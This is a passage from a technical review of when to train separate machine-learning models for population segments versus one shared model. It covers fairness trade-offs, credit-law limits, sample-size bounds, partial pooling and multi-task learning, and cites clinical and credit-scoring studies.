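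The benefit is smaller when averaged over the whole population. If the minority makes up 10% of patients, a single model that follows the majority's rule is off by 40 points for the minority and exact for everyone else, so its average error is 4 points. Wang and colleagues prove that the average gain from splitting cannot exceed the minority's share times the disagreement in the minority.

In practice the class of models is limited, and then the case with different rules and different inputs is harder to predict:

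| | Similar inputs | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rules | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| Different rules | Largest benefit | Depends on how flexible the single model is |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a single feature. Suppose the feature is centred at −3 in one segment and at 3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The right answer is "yes" above −3 in the first segment and "yes" below 3 in the second. A model with one threshold can fit either segment perfectly, but is then wrong at least half the time in the other, so the benefit of splitting is 1/2. A model that answers "yes" between −3 and 3 is almost perfect in both segments, so splitting gains almost nothing.

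The benefit of splitting describes one particular population, while the cost of coupling is a worst case, so the benefit of splitting is more useful to a developer deciding whether to split.

### Tests on 40 datasets

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on 40 public datasets from the OpenML collection. They split each dataset into two segments by its first yes-or-no feature, so the segments came from real data but were not necessarily meaningful. Each segment had between 8,000 and 10,000 examples. They compared separate models with a single model trained for the worse-off segment, first using logistic regression and then decision trees of depth 7.

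Splitting brought little benefit in any dataset where the two segments' best models were similar. It helped a lot in the only two datasets where the best models clearly differed but the inputs were similar. When both the best models and the inputs differed, splitting noticeably improved logistic regression in every dataset but did little for decision trees in some. This fits the idea that a more flexible single model can handle both segments.

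The results agree with the theory, but two datasets provide little evidence for the case where splitting should matter most. Wang and colleagues also chose large segments to limit the effect of scarce data, so their experiments don't show whether splitting would help a small segment.

A developer can also estimate the benefit of separate models without training the best single model. Wang and colleagues do this for the false error rate, which is the higher of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. They train one classifier to predict the segment from the inputs and another for each segment to predict the outcome, then use these predictions in two small optimisation problems. On simulated data with 10,000 examples per segment, their estimate was closer to the true benefit than the estimate from training and comparing single and separate models directly.

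### Choosing the models together

So far each segment simply gets its most accurate model. But a developer may also care how the segments compare, for example whether a lender accepts similar shares of applicants from each. The most accurate models may not meet this goal when put together. The decoupling algorithm of Dwork and colleagues therefore chooses the models jointly:

1. In each segment, train several candidate models that give different numbers of "yes" answers. For each number, keep the most accurate model.
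2. Form every combination of one candidate per segment.
3. Calculate a joint loss for each combination and return the combination with the lowest.

In practice, the candidates can be one scoring model with different cut-offs. The joint loss states how much accuracy the developer will give up for similar treatment. One option is

λ × (overall error rate) + (1 − λ) × Σ_k |a_k − ā|,

where a_k is the share of segment k that the model accepts, ā is the plain average of these shares, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

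Suppose there are two segments of 100 applicants each, with the following candidates:

| Applicants accepted | Errors in segment 1 | Errors in segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 8 | 22 |

The most accurate choice is to accept 50 people from segment 1 and 30 from segment 2, which gives 14 errors among 200 people, or 7%. The acceptance rates of 50% and 30% are each 10 points from their average. With λ = 0.5, the joint loss is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.135. Accepting 40 from each segment raises the error rate to 11% but removes the difference in acceptance rates, so the joint loss falls to 0.055. This is the lowest joint loss of the nine combinations, so the algorithm would choose it. With λ = 1, only accuracy counts, so the algorithm would choose 50 and 30.

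Keeping only the most accurate candidate for each number of acceptances is safe if the joint loss is monotonic. This means that, with the number of acceptances in each segment fixed, more errors in a segment never lower the joint loss. Dwork and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds the combination with the lowest joint loss on the training data, provided the learner finds the most accurate candidates.

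Some plausible fairness goals are not monotonic. Let ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 be the error rates in two segments, and consider the joint loss

(1 − λ)(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) + λ|ℓ_1 − ℓ_2|.

If the error rates are 10% and 20% and λ is 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. Raising the first segment's error to 20% lowers the loss to 0.08, although neither segment's error falls. Dwork and colleagues show that this loss is monotonic only when λ is at most 0.5. When λ is exactly 0.5, the loss equals the higher of the two error rates, which is the worst-group objective.

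The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of segments. A segment of 1,000 people can have up to 1,001 candidate models, so two such segments give about a million combinations and five give about 10¹⁵. If the developer fixes the number of acceptances in advance, each segment needs only one model and no search is needed.

Separate models can also change which mistakes occur without changing how many. Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise suits in photographs, using 462 pictures of men in suits and 44 of women in suits. The single classifier ranked a picture of a woman in a tuxedo, an outfit more typical of the men, among the women most likely to be wearing a suit. The classifier trained on women's suits ranked this picture lower. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate, and Dwork and colleagues present the example only as an anecdote.

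### Groups that depend on the label

Routing can't separate groups that depend on the label. In Waterbirds, a system can route pictures by background but not by bird type, so the model for land backgrounds receives both kinds of bird.

ERM can favour a land model that ignores waterbirds, because the model's training data contain 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds. A model that recognises half of these waterbirds but mistakes 1% of the landbirds for waterbirds makes 28 + 35 = 63 errors. A model that always predicts "landbird" makes 56, so it has the lower training error.

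The imbalance is less extreme on water backgrounds, which contain 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024). Always answering "waterbird" is right for 85.2% of them. A system that routes by background and then gives each segment's most common answer is therefore 95.0% accurate on the training data, without using any information about the bird itself. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), half of each bird type appears on each background in the test data, so the same system is only 50% accurate there.

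This is consistent with the guarantee, because the mix of birds within each background differs between the training and test data. Landbirds make up 98.4% of the land pictures in training but 77.8% in the test set.

Routing removes the original shortcut, since every picture that reaches the land model has a land background. But the land model's training data is still imbalanced, with 62 landbirds for each waterbird. The developer could give the two labels equal weight within each segment, but the land model would still have to learn what waterbirds look like from 56 pictures, while a global model has 1,113. So reweighting a global model or retraining its last layer is a more natural remedy here.

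### Uncertain and unseen segments

A system can also send cases to the wrong model. In the running example, a person who gets the other segment's model has an expected excess error of 0.5. The pooled model's excess error is only 0.005 in A, so splitting raises A's error if the system misroutes more than 1% of its members. Splitting lowers B's error as long as the system misroutes fewer than 81% of its members, because the pooled model performs so badly on B. Splitting lowers the average error for the whole population if the system misroutes fewer than 9% of people.

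These figures assume that the developer knew the true segments in training. If the developer instead uses the same imperfect rule in training and deployment, each model adapts to the people it will receive. The guarantee then applies to the segments the rule defines, but members of a true segment whom the rule misplaces can still do worse, like the tenth of B who live in the south in the earlier example.

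Mistakes are most likely near the boundary between two clusters, where two almost identical people can get different models. Some cases do not clearly belong to either cluster. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives the example of Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds show both land and water, and argues that a single group label hides this uncertainty.

One solution is to average the models' predictions, weighting each by the probability that the case belongs to that model's segment. Suppose a person in the running example is equally likely to belong to A or B. Picking one model gives an excess error of 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.25. Averaging the two predictions gives an excess error of 0.125 whichever segment the person belongs to.

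Segments can also overlap, as when a patient is over eighty and attends a particular hospital. The developer then needs a rule for choosing between the models, or a separate model for the combination. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in two groups could choose either model. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which combinations of attributes to consider and how finely to divide the population.

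A case from a segment that was absent in training has no model of its own. If the segments are clusters, the system may not detect this, because every case has a nearest centre, however far away. The error can then be higher than with a global model. In the earlier example, the third segment's coefficients are as far from θ_A as θ_B is, but in the opposite direction. Its excess error is 0.605 under the pooled model, 0.5 under A's model and 2² × 0.5 = 2 under B's. A developer can keep a global model for cases far from every cluster, but this would not help the third segment if its features resembled those of the other segments.

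### Legal limits

Even if an attribute identifies the segments perfectly, the law may forbid using it. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions prohibit using different models, or different weights in one model, for people who differ in a protected attribute, for example in hiring. Lawyers call this "disparate treatment". The rules are often less strict in medicine, where Wang and colleagues argue that using a sensitive attribute to make predictions more accurate can be legal and ethical.

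Wang and colleagues cite age in US credit law as an exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from discriminating by age. However, Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age to predict whether applicants will repay, as long as it does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

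The official commentary on this rule covers separate models under the name "age-split scorecards". A lender may use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Because the second covers a wide age range that includes the elderly, the system does not count as scoring age under the regulation. If the lender puts elderly applicants in a narrower age range, the system does score age, and the lender must ensure that it does not disadvantage them as a class. A separate model for the elderly could therefore break the rule even if it is more accurate.

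The exception does not extend to race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Unless another law permits or requires it, a lender may not consider these in any aspect of a credit transaction, so it can't use them to assign applicants to separate models. It must also evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) kept the age exception. It ended liability under the regulation for neutral practices that merely affect protected groups differently, and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two organisations sued in October to overturn these three changes, but did not challenge the age exception (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

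The change in liability matters for segments based on neutral variables such as postcodes, which can correlate closely with race. Under the amended rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

Where the law forbids routing by an attribute, a developer may still be able to use the attribute to train a single model. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use it to balance the two groups' losses during training, but the finished model does not take it as an input. Whether this is lawful depends on the rule, and a ban on considering race in any aspect of a transaction might cover training too.

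## What small segments cost

A separate model can do worse than the global model it replaces, even where routing is lawful and reliable. Splitting removes the error that comes from conflicting rules but adds random error, because each model learns only from its own segment's data. The random error tends to be largest in the smallest segment, which is often the one the developer wanted to help.

### How fast a segment's model learns

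Suppose a developer has n_g examples from segment g and picks the model with the lowest training error from a finite class H. Each model's training error differs from its true error by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that at least one of the |H| models is off by more than t is at most

2|H| exp(−2n_g t²).

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

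t = √(log(2|H|/δ) / (2n_g)).

The chosen model's measured error may be up to t too low, and the truly best model's up to t too high, so with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's excess error is at most 2t. Apart from constants, this is √(log|H| / n_g), which Deng and Hsu give as the best rate for a group considered on its own.

With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound is 46 percentage points for 100 examples and 4.6 points for 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. The number of candidates matters much less, since going from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only 28%. For infinite classes, such as all linear classifiers, the bound scales as √(d log n_g / n_g), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

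Deng and Hsu also bound the error of separate models on a larger group made up of k segments, such as all women when the segments are combinations of sex and age. The excess error on the larger group is at most

9 Σ_i w_i √(log(8|G||H|/δ) / n_i),

where w_i is the share of the group in segment i, n_i is that segment's number of training examples and |G| is the number of groups. If the group has n examples in total, n_i is about w_i n, so the bound is proportional to Σ_i √w_i / √n. The sum of the √w_i is 1 for a single segment and √k for k equal segments, which is the worst case. Dividing a group into 16 equal segments therefore makes the bound four times as large. For a 90/10 split like the one in the running example, the sum is only √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.26. In the worst case the bound grows with √|G|, whereas MGL-Tree, the method that Deng and Hsu propose, needs only √log|G|.

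These bounds are better at showing how error changes with sample size than at predicting the error itself. With 1,000 models, δ = 0.05 and three groups (two segments and the whole population), the second bound exceeds 100% for any segment with fewer than about 1,060 examples, though a real model may do well with far fewer.

### The break-even point

In the running example the cost can be calculated exactly. A least-squares model fitted only to people from B has no bias, because B's outcomes really do follow a linear rule. All its excess error comes from having few examples. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) states the expected value for d normally distributed features and noise variance σ²:

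σ²d / (n − d − 1), for n > d + 1.

For a given set of features X, the errors in the coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over random draws of independent standard normal features is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1. The expected excess error is the sum of the d diagonal entries of the averaged covariance, which gives the formula σ²d/(n − d − 1).

With 20 features and noise variance 1, B's own model has an expected excess error of 20 / (n_B − 21), where n_B is the number of training examples from B:

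| Examples from B | Excess error of B's own model |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.222 |
| 50 | 0.690 |
| 70 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 0.253 |
| 181 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.042 |

The pooled model has an excess error of 0.405 in B. B's own model does worse than this with 50 examples and better with 100, and the two are equal at about 70. The reweighted model has an excess error of only 0.125 in B, and B's own model needs 181 examples to match it. A developer with 100 examples from B could therefore improve on the pooled model in B by splitting, but reweighting would reduce the error in B further, while increasing it in A.

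These comparisons leave out the random error of the two shared models, which are also trained on limited data. In a rough calculation where A has nine times as many people as B, including this error lowers the break-even points to about 67 and 140. The choice between the pooled model and a separate one makes little difference for A. For example, when B has 70 people and A has 630, A's excess error is about 0.036 with the pooled model and 0.033 with its own.

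A better method of fitting B's data alone would not help much. According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), when the features are normal, no method can guarantee a lower excess error than least squares over all possible coefficients. Normal features are almost the easiest case, so real data could need more examples. To do better, a developer has to use more than B's examples, such as data from A or prior knowledge of the coefficients.

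More generally, if a shared model has an excess error of E in the segment, a separate linear model does better once

n > d + 1 + dσ² / E.

Doubling the noise variance raises the segment size at which a separate model breaks even with the pooled model from 70 to about 120. Halving the squared distance between the two rules has the same effect, because pooling then adds less error. Doubling the number of features raises the break-even size from 70 to about 140, so a developer who collects many measurements on each person needs larger segments to justify splitting.

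Splitting too finely increases error in the same way. With 200 people from B, the segment's own model has an excess error of 0.112. If the developer divides them again by an attribute unrelated to the outcome, the model for each half of 100 people has an excess error of 0.253. With four quarters of 50 people, the excess error is 0.690, and the pooled model would have been better for B.

### When a simple choice is nearly optimal

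*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in a certain worst-case sense, a developer doesn't need anything more sophisticated than one shared model or fully separate models.

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train models together without sharing their raw data. Each client corresponds to a segment. Under the standard method, FedAvg, a server sends out a shared model, the clients train it for a few steps on their own data, and the server averages the resulting models. The alternative is purely local training, in which each client trains its own model only on its own data.

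Suppose m clients have N examples in total. Let w_i be the best parameters for client i, n_i its number of examples and w̄ the average of the w_i, weighted by n_i. The disagreement between clients is

R² = Σ_i (n_i / N) ‖w_i − w̄‖².

Leaving out constants, the average excess errors are:

| Strategy | Excess error |
|---|---|
| One shared model | 1/N + R² |
| Separate models | m/N |
| Best that any method can guarantee | 1/N + min(R², m/N) |

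The shared model learns from all N examples, but disagreement between segments adds to its error. Separate models avoid this error, but each learns from only about N/m examples. If R² is below m/N, the first row matches the third, and if R² is above m/N, the second row does. One of the two simple strategies is therefore always minimax optimal, meaning that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The developer can choose between them without knowing R² by training both and keeping whichever has the lower test error.

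In the running example, R² is 0.045, the same as the pooled model's average excess error. For models with d parameters, the threshold becomes dm/N, which here is 40/N. This equals 0.045 when N is about 890, or 89 people in B. The exact calculation gave about 70, so the rule of thumb is fairly close.

The conditions are restrictive, however. The loss must be bounded, smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Logistic regression can qualify if its inputs are bounded and each client has enough data, but neural networks generally do not. Squared error with normally distributed outcomes is unbounded, so the running example doesn't strictly qualify either.

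The lower limit on what any method can achieve also assumes that clients have similar numbers of examples. That excludes the typical case of a large majority and a small minority, where it may be best to give the majority its own model and use the shared model for the minority.

Ignoring constants is probably the biggest limitation in practice, because a method that halves the error counts as no improvement. Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple strategies are enough for real problems. In the journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), they add that training a shared model and then fine-tuning it on each client's data is also minimax optimal under further conditions.

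### Tests on credit data

Lenders have compared single models with separate ones for decades. A scorecard gives an applicant points for characteristics such as income or time with the bank, and the total indicates the risk of default. Many lenders use several scorecards for different kinds of customer, which usually improves performance by 5% to 10%, according to one industry estimate.

Bijak and Thomas (2012), in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, tested this on two sets of loan applications from British banks and one set of customers from a European credit bureau. They compared a single logistic regression with three kinds of segmented model. For two, they first divided customers with a decision tree and then fitted a logistic regression in each segment. For the third, they chose the segments and fitted the regressions at the same time.

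They measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repays, so the Gini coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Data | Customers | Defaulters | Result on held-out customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 7,835 | 1,395 | Single model 3 to 5 points better than the tree-then-regression models |
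| Second bank | 39,858 | 1,723 | Similar |
| Credit bureau | 186,574 | 7,030 | Similar |

At the first bank, the segmented models were 2 to 3 points better than the single model on the training data, so a developer who looked only at those figures would have chosen the wrong model. Bijak and Thomas required at least 100 defaulters in every segment, and the scorecards had at most ten characteristics, but the segmented models still overfitted.

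Segmentation also failed to help with the credit-bureau data, where every segment with its own scorecard had at least 500 defaulters, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The likelier reason is that the labelling rules barely differed between segments. Bijak and Thomas also built an artificial dataset in which a characteristic raised the risk of default in one group and lowered it in another. On that dataset, choosing the segments and regressions together clearly beat the single model. Methods that built a tree first and then fitted regressions gained little, because their trees split customers by default rate and left people with opposite rules in the same segment. Bijak and Thomas think such reversals are rare in banking.

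The Gini coefficients in the comparison cover all customers together, so performance on a small segment could have improved or worsened a lot without changing the result.

Pieters (2026), in *Evaluating machine learning models for credit risk prediction across retail segments*, does report results by segment. This dissertation for a master's degree in business administration uses 79,130 loans from a South African retail lender, divided into three credit products. Pieters used AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains and combines many kinds of model, with 199 variables from a credit bureau. The global model did not receive the product as an input. On held-out loans, its AUC was 0.785, compared with 0.772 for the separate models together. It was also ahead on each product:

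| Product | Training loans | AUC of global model | AUC of separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,254 | 0.821 | 0.742 |
| B | 6,639 | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| C | 34,670 | 0.777 | 0.772 |

Separate models reduced performance more in smaller segments, as one would expect if the rules are similar across segments and the examples are few. Even 3,254 loans were too few for a flexible model with up to 199 inputs.

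This is one student study that used a single random split and reported no confidence intervals. The lender's default rates are confidential, but if a tenth of the loans defaulted, each AUC for Product A would have a standard error of about 0.02. The difference of 0.08 would then be hard to explain by chance, while the difference of less than 0.005 for Product C could easily be noise. The comparison may also have been uneven, because AutoGluon built 76 models on the combined data but only 19 for Product A and nine for Product B.

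### Where splitting has helped

Splitting has a better record with simple models. In *The benefits of segmentation*, Breed and Verster (2017) divided the data in three different ways and fitted a logistic regression in each segment. They compared the results with those of five non-linear methods, including neural networks and gradient boosting, trained on the undivided data. The six datasets covered direct marketing, protein structure, credit applications, wine quality, chess endgames and insurance claims.

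A segmented regression came first on wine quality and insurance claims, second on three of the other datasets and third on chess. The three segmented methods had average ranks of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 8, ahead of gradient boosting at 4.2. No non-linear method was as consistent. For example, memory-based reasoning, which predicts from the most similar past cases, came first on protein structure but seventh on direct marketing.

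Breed and Verster conclude that segmentation benefits linear models on all six datasets. But they report no results for logistic regression without segments, so the study does not show how much the segments added. Some of the non-linear comparisons were also weak, since those methods mostly ran with default settings and the neural network for direct marketing had a Gini coefficient of zero. The study provides stronger evidence that several linear models can approximate a curved relationship than that the populations contained conflicting rules.

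Large census datasets can support fine segments. Deng and Hsu predicted employment in California for groups defined by race, sex and age. Both methods they compared mostly used models for the finest groups, such as men under 35 of one race, and predictions for most groups were better than a single model's. For income in the same state, the method that relied on the finest groups appeared to overfit, and it did worse on many groups than the method that also used models for broader groups. The best degree of splitting can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted, even within the same population.

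### When personal data make predictions worse

People who reveal their age, sex or HIV status to a model might reasonably expect a more accurate prediction in return. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this expectation into two conditions for the "fair use" of group attributes. Let h_0 be a generic model trained without the attributes, and h_g the predictions that a personalised model makes for people who report group g. For every group g and every other group g′, the conditions are:

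1. **Rationality:** R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0). The group does at least as well as it would with the generic model.
2. **Envy-freeness:** R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′). The group does at least as well as it would by reporting a different group.

If either condition fails, members of the group would get better predictions on average by withholding the attribute or lying about it. A developer can check both conditions by training only one additional model, the generic one.

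Separate models always meet both conditions on their own training data, because each has the lowest error in its group that its model class allows. On new people, they can fail both. In the running example, with 50 people from B and 450 from A, B's own model has an excess error of 0.690 in B, compared with 0.405 for the pooled model and about 0.55 for A's model, even though A's model uses the wrong rule for B.

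Suriyakumar and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions for each group in six clinical datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the test error fell compared with the generic model, so negative numbers mean harm:

| Dataset | Patients | Groups | Everyone | Group that gained most | Group that gained least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
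| Cardiac patients, eICU database | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 4 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Hospital mortality | 25,366 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Severity of illness (SAPS) | 7,797 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Splitting reduced the overall error in five of the six datasets, yet in four of them some group's error rose by more than 7 points. The largest increase was in the SAPS data, where the groups combined age with HIV status. That dataset is fairly large, but probably few of its patients had HIV. In the heart disease data, the test set was a fifth of 181 patients, or about nine people per group, so the error figures for those groups are very unreliable.

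Personalisation can also do harm without splitting the data. The usual approach in medicine is to keep one model and add a yes-or-no input for each attribute, which only shifts a group's predictions up or down. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with 101 patients:

| Group | Patients | Truly ill | Errors of generic model | Errors of personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
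| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generic model predicts that everybody is healthy. The personalised model can adjust for age and sex separately, but it cannot treat young women as an exception. It halves the total number of errors but misclassifies every young woman. More data would not help, but an input for each combination of age and sex would.

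Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this approach with logistic regression on six datasets. They report that at least one group suffered a statistically significant violation of fair use in four datasets when they measured the error rate. The count was five for AUC and also five for the reliability of the predicted probabilities. These counts are approximate, since their detailed results seem to show error-rate violations in five datasets. They also used a 10% significance level, at which six independent, uncorrected tests would flag at least one group by chance 47% of the time.

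A separate case study covered 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Adding these attributes lowered the overall error in predicting death by 1.4 points, but raised the error by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". For the latter group, the error would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. The simplest remedy is to give a harmed group the generic model's predictions. Its members then don't need to be asked for the attributes, provided the system can identify them without that information.

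It is hard to know which groups are harmed. With 100 training examples from B in the running example, the average squared error of the segment's own model is 0.405 − 0.253 = 0.152 lower than the pooled model's. But the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of about 1.76, so a 95% confidence interval would typically exclude zero only with about (1.96 × 1.76 / 0.152)² ≈ 500 test cases from B. A developer who had those 500 cases could instead add them to the training data, which would reduce the excess error of B's own model to about 0.035.

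## Sharing data between segment models

A developer with 50 examples from a segment can use partial pooling, which estimates the segment's model from both those examples and other segments' data. This is often more accurate than fitting a model to the segment alone or fitting a single model to everyone.

### Averaging two models

In the running example, let θ̂_B be the coefficients estimated from B's data alone and θ_P the coefficients of the pooled model. The simplest kind of partial pooling is a weighted average,

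wθ̂_B + (1 − w)θ_P,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. In B, the segment's own model has an expected excess error of V = 20 / (n_B − 21) and the pooled model has one of 0.405. If we treat the pooled coefficients as fixed, the expected excess error of the average is

w²V + (1 − w)² × 0.405.

This is lowest when w = 0.405 / (0.405 + V), where it equals 0.405V / (0.405 + V).

| Examples from B | B's own model | Pooled model | Best weight on B's own model | Weighted average |
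|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.222 | 0.405 | 0.15 | 0.343 |
| 50 | 0.690 | 0.405 | 0.37 | 0.255 |
| 70 | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.50 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.405 | 0.62 | 0.156 |
| 500 | 0.042 | 0.405 | 0.91 | 0.038 |

The weighted average beats both models at every size. It helps most at the break-even point of about 70 examples, where it halves the error. It can never cut the smaller of the two models' errors by more than half, because the lowest possible error is that smaller error multiplied by the larger error's share of their sum, which is at least a half. Partial pooling is therefore compatible with the theorem of the alternative that Chen and colleagues proved, which favours the extremes but ignores constant factors such as two.

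In practice the pooled coefficients have random error too. If A has nine times as many people as B and the developer averages the two segments' own models, the lowest expected error is about 0.30 with 50 examples from B and about 0.17 with 100. Unlike reweighting, partial pooling lets A keep its own model.

### Choosing the weight

The developer does not know that the pooled model's excess error in B is 0.405, but can measure the squared distance between the two sets of coefficients. This distance averages 0.405 + V, because random error adds to the real difference. The best weight is 1 − V / (0.405 + V), so the developer can estimate it by using the measured distance as the denominator.

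James–Stein shrinkage is a refined version of this idea. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, use it to pull a regression on a small sample towards a regression on a large one. The weight on the small sample is

w = 1 − (d − 2)σ² / D²,

or zero if this is negative. Here d is the number of coefficients and σ² the noise variance. D² is the squared distance between the two estimates, after rescaling so that each coefficient from the small sample has error variance σ². With 20 coefficients and σ² = 1, noise alone would make D² about 20, which gives a weight of only 0.1. If D² is 200, the weight is 0.91.

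The work came from a problem at Google, which had a small panel of consumers chosen at random and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers. The volunteers might differ from the population Google wanted to predict. With three or more coefficients, James–Stein shrinkage has a lower expected total error than an estimate from the small sample alone, however different the volunteers are. The same is true of a related method in the paper when there are at least five coefficients and ten degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. In simulations with a single mean to estimate, ignoring the larger sample was better when the two populations differed a lot.

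The improvement shrinks towards zero as the populations move apart, which is consistent with the earlier result that no method has a lower worst-case error than least squares. The improvement is in the total error, and individual coefficients can become less accurate.

### Many segments

In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write the parameters of segment r as θ_r = θ_0 + δ_r, where θ_0 is shared by all segments and δ_r is the segment's departure from it. A global model sets every departure to zero, and separate models leave the departures unrestricted. Methods in between limit them.

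A hierarchical model does this by treating the segments as draws from a common distribution. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of clinical trials that borrow data from outside patients, sets out three levels:

1. The data in segment k depend on that segment's parameter, θ_k.
2. The parameters θ_k follow a normal distribution with mean θ_0 and variance ω².
3. The values of θ_0 and ω² have probability distributions of their own, which the data update.

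If θ_0 and ω² are known and segment k's own estimate has variance V_k, the best weight on that estimate is ω² / (ω² + V_k). This is the earlier formula with ω² in place of 0.405. Estimates for segments with little data therefore move further towards the common mean. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) points out that these segments also get less weight in estimating that mean.

Segments can also form a hierarchy. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, predict whether hospital patients will die or be readmitted within 30 days. Their hundreds of narrow diagnosis groups belong to about 25 broad categories, so each coefficient is the sum of a common effect, a category effect and a diagnosis effect. A penalty shrinks these effects towards zero unless the data support them, and allows a nonzero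 diagnosis effect only where the category and common effects are also nonzero.

In simulations with 40 diagnosis groups, this method had the highest average AUC when each group had 30 or 50 patients. With 200 patients per group, all the penalised regressions performed similarly. The simulated data followed the same hierarchy as the model, which favours the method. A simpler penalty that did not enforce the hierarchy was no better than an ordinary penalised regression.

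Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, fit the shared part first. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit one lasso to all the data.
2. For each segment, subtract (1 − α) times the overall model's prediction from the outcome.
3. Fit a second lasso to what remains, with a penalty 1/α times as large on features that the overall model did not use.

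With α = 1 this gives separate models, and with α = 0 it stays close to the overall model. Craig and colleagues chose α by cross-validation for each of three cancers, and predicted how long patients would remain free of disease. The table gives the share of comparable pairs of patients that each model ranked in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Cancer | Patients | Overall model | Separate model | Pretrained lasso |
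|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The smallest segment, pancreatic cancer, gained the most, as expected with partial pooling. But the test set held a fifth of the patients, including only about 14 with pancreatic cancer, so the gain could easily be much smaller in a new sample.

### Shared layers with separate heads

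A neural network can share its early layers among all segments and give each segment its own output layer, or head. This is a form of multi-task learning, in which predicting for each segment is a separate task. Data from all segments train the shared layers, while only a segment's own examples train its head.

Sharing layers helps because each segment's head has fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose the rules of many segments in the running example depended on the same five combinations of the 20 features, and the shared layers had learned these combinations. With 50 examples, a linear head for B would have an expected excess error of 5 / (50 − 5 − 1) = 0.114, compared with 0.690 for a separate model of all 20 features. But if B's rule depended on something the shared layers had discarded, the head could not recover it.

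Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018), in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, combined separate heads with clustering to predict deaths among 32,686 intensive-care patients. They counted a decision not to resuscitate, or to give comfort care only, as a death. The inputs were 29 vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours, along with age, sex and ethnicity. The method had three steps:

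1. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduced each patient's record to 100 numbers.
2. A Gaussian mixture divided the patients into three cohorts by these numbers.
3. A network with a shared recurrent layer and separate output layers for the cohorts predicted deaths from the 36th hour onwards.

The multi-task model had a higher AUC than the global model in every cohort:

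| Cohort | Patients | Deaths | AUC of global model | AUC of multi-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,862 | 3.4% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 6,434 | 1.7% | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 14,390 | 12.4% | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Macro average | | | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| All patients together | 32,686 | 7.0% | 0.852 | 0.858 |

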